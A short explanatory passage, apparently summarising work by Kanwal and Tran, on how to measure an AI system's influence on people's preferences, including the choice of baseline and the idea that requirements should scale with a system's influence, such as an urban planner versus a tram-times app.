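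The size of an influence depends heavily on the baseline. Nudging Diana is as large an influence as converting Bob when compared with doing nothing, but it may be no influence at all when compared with what a human trainer would do. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that doing nothing is a poor baseline when existing preferences come from discrimination or addiction, since leaving those preferences alone may do more harm than changing them. They don't specify the tolerances, the baseline or the measures of conflict, and they say their five limits are one reasonable set among others.

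Collecting all this from every resident would be a heavy burden, and asking the questions might change what people want. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A planner that will shape where Ana lives for the next ten years would need to meet them, but an app that displays tram times would not.
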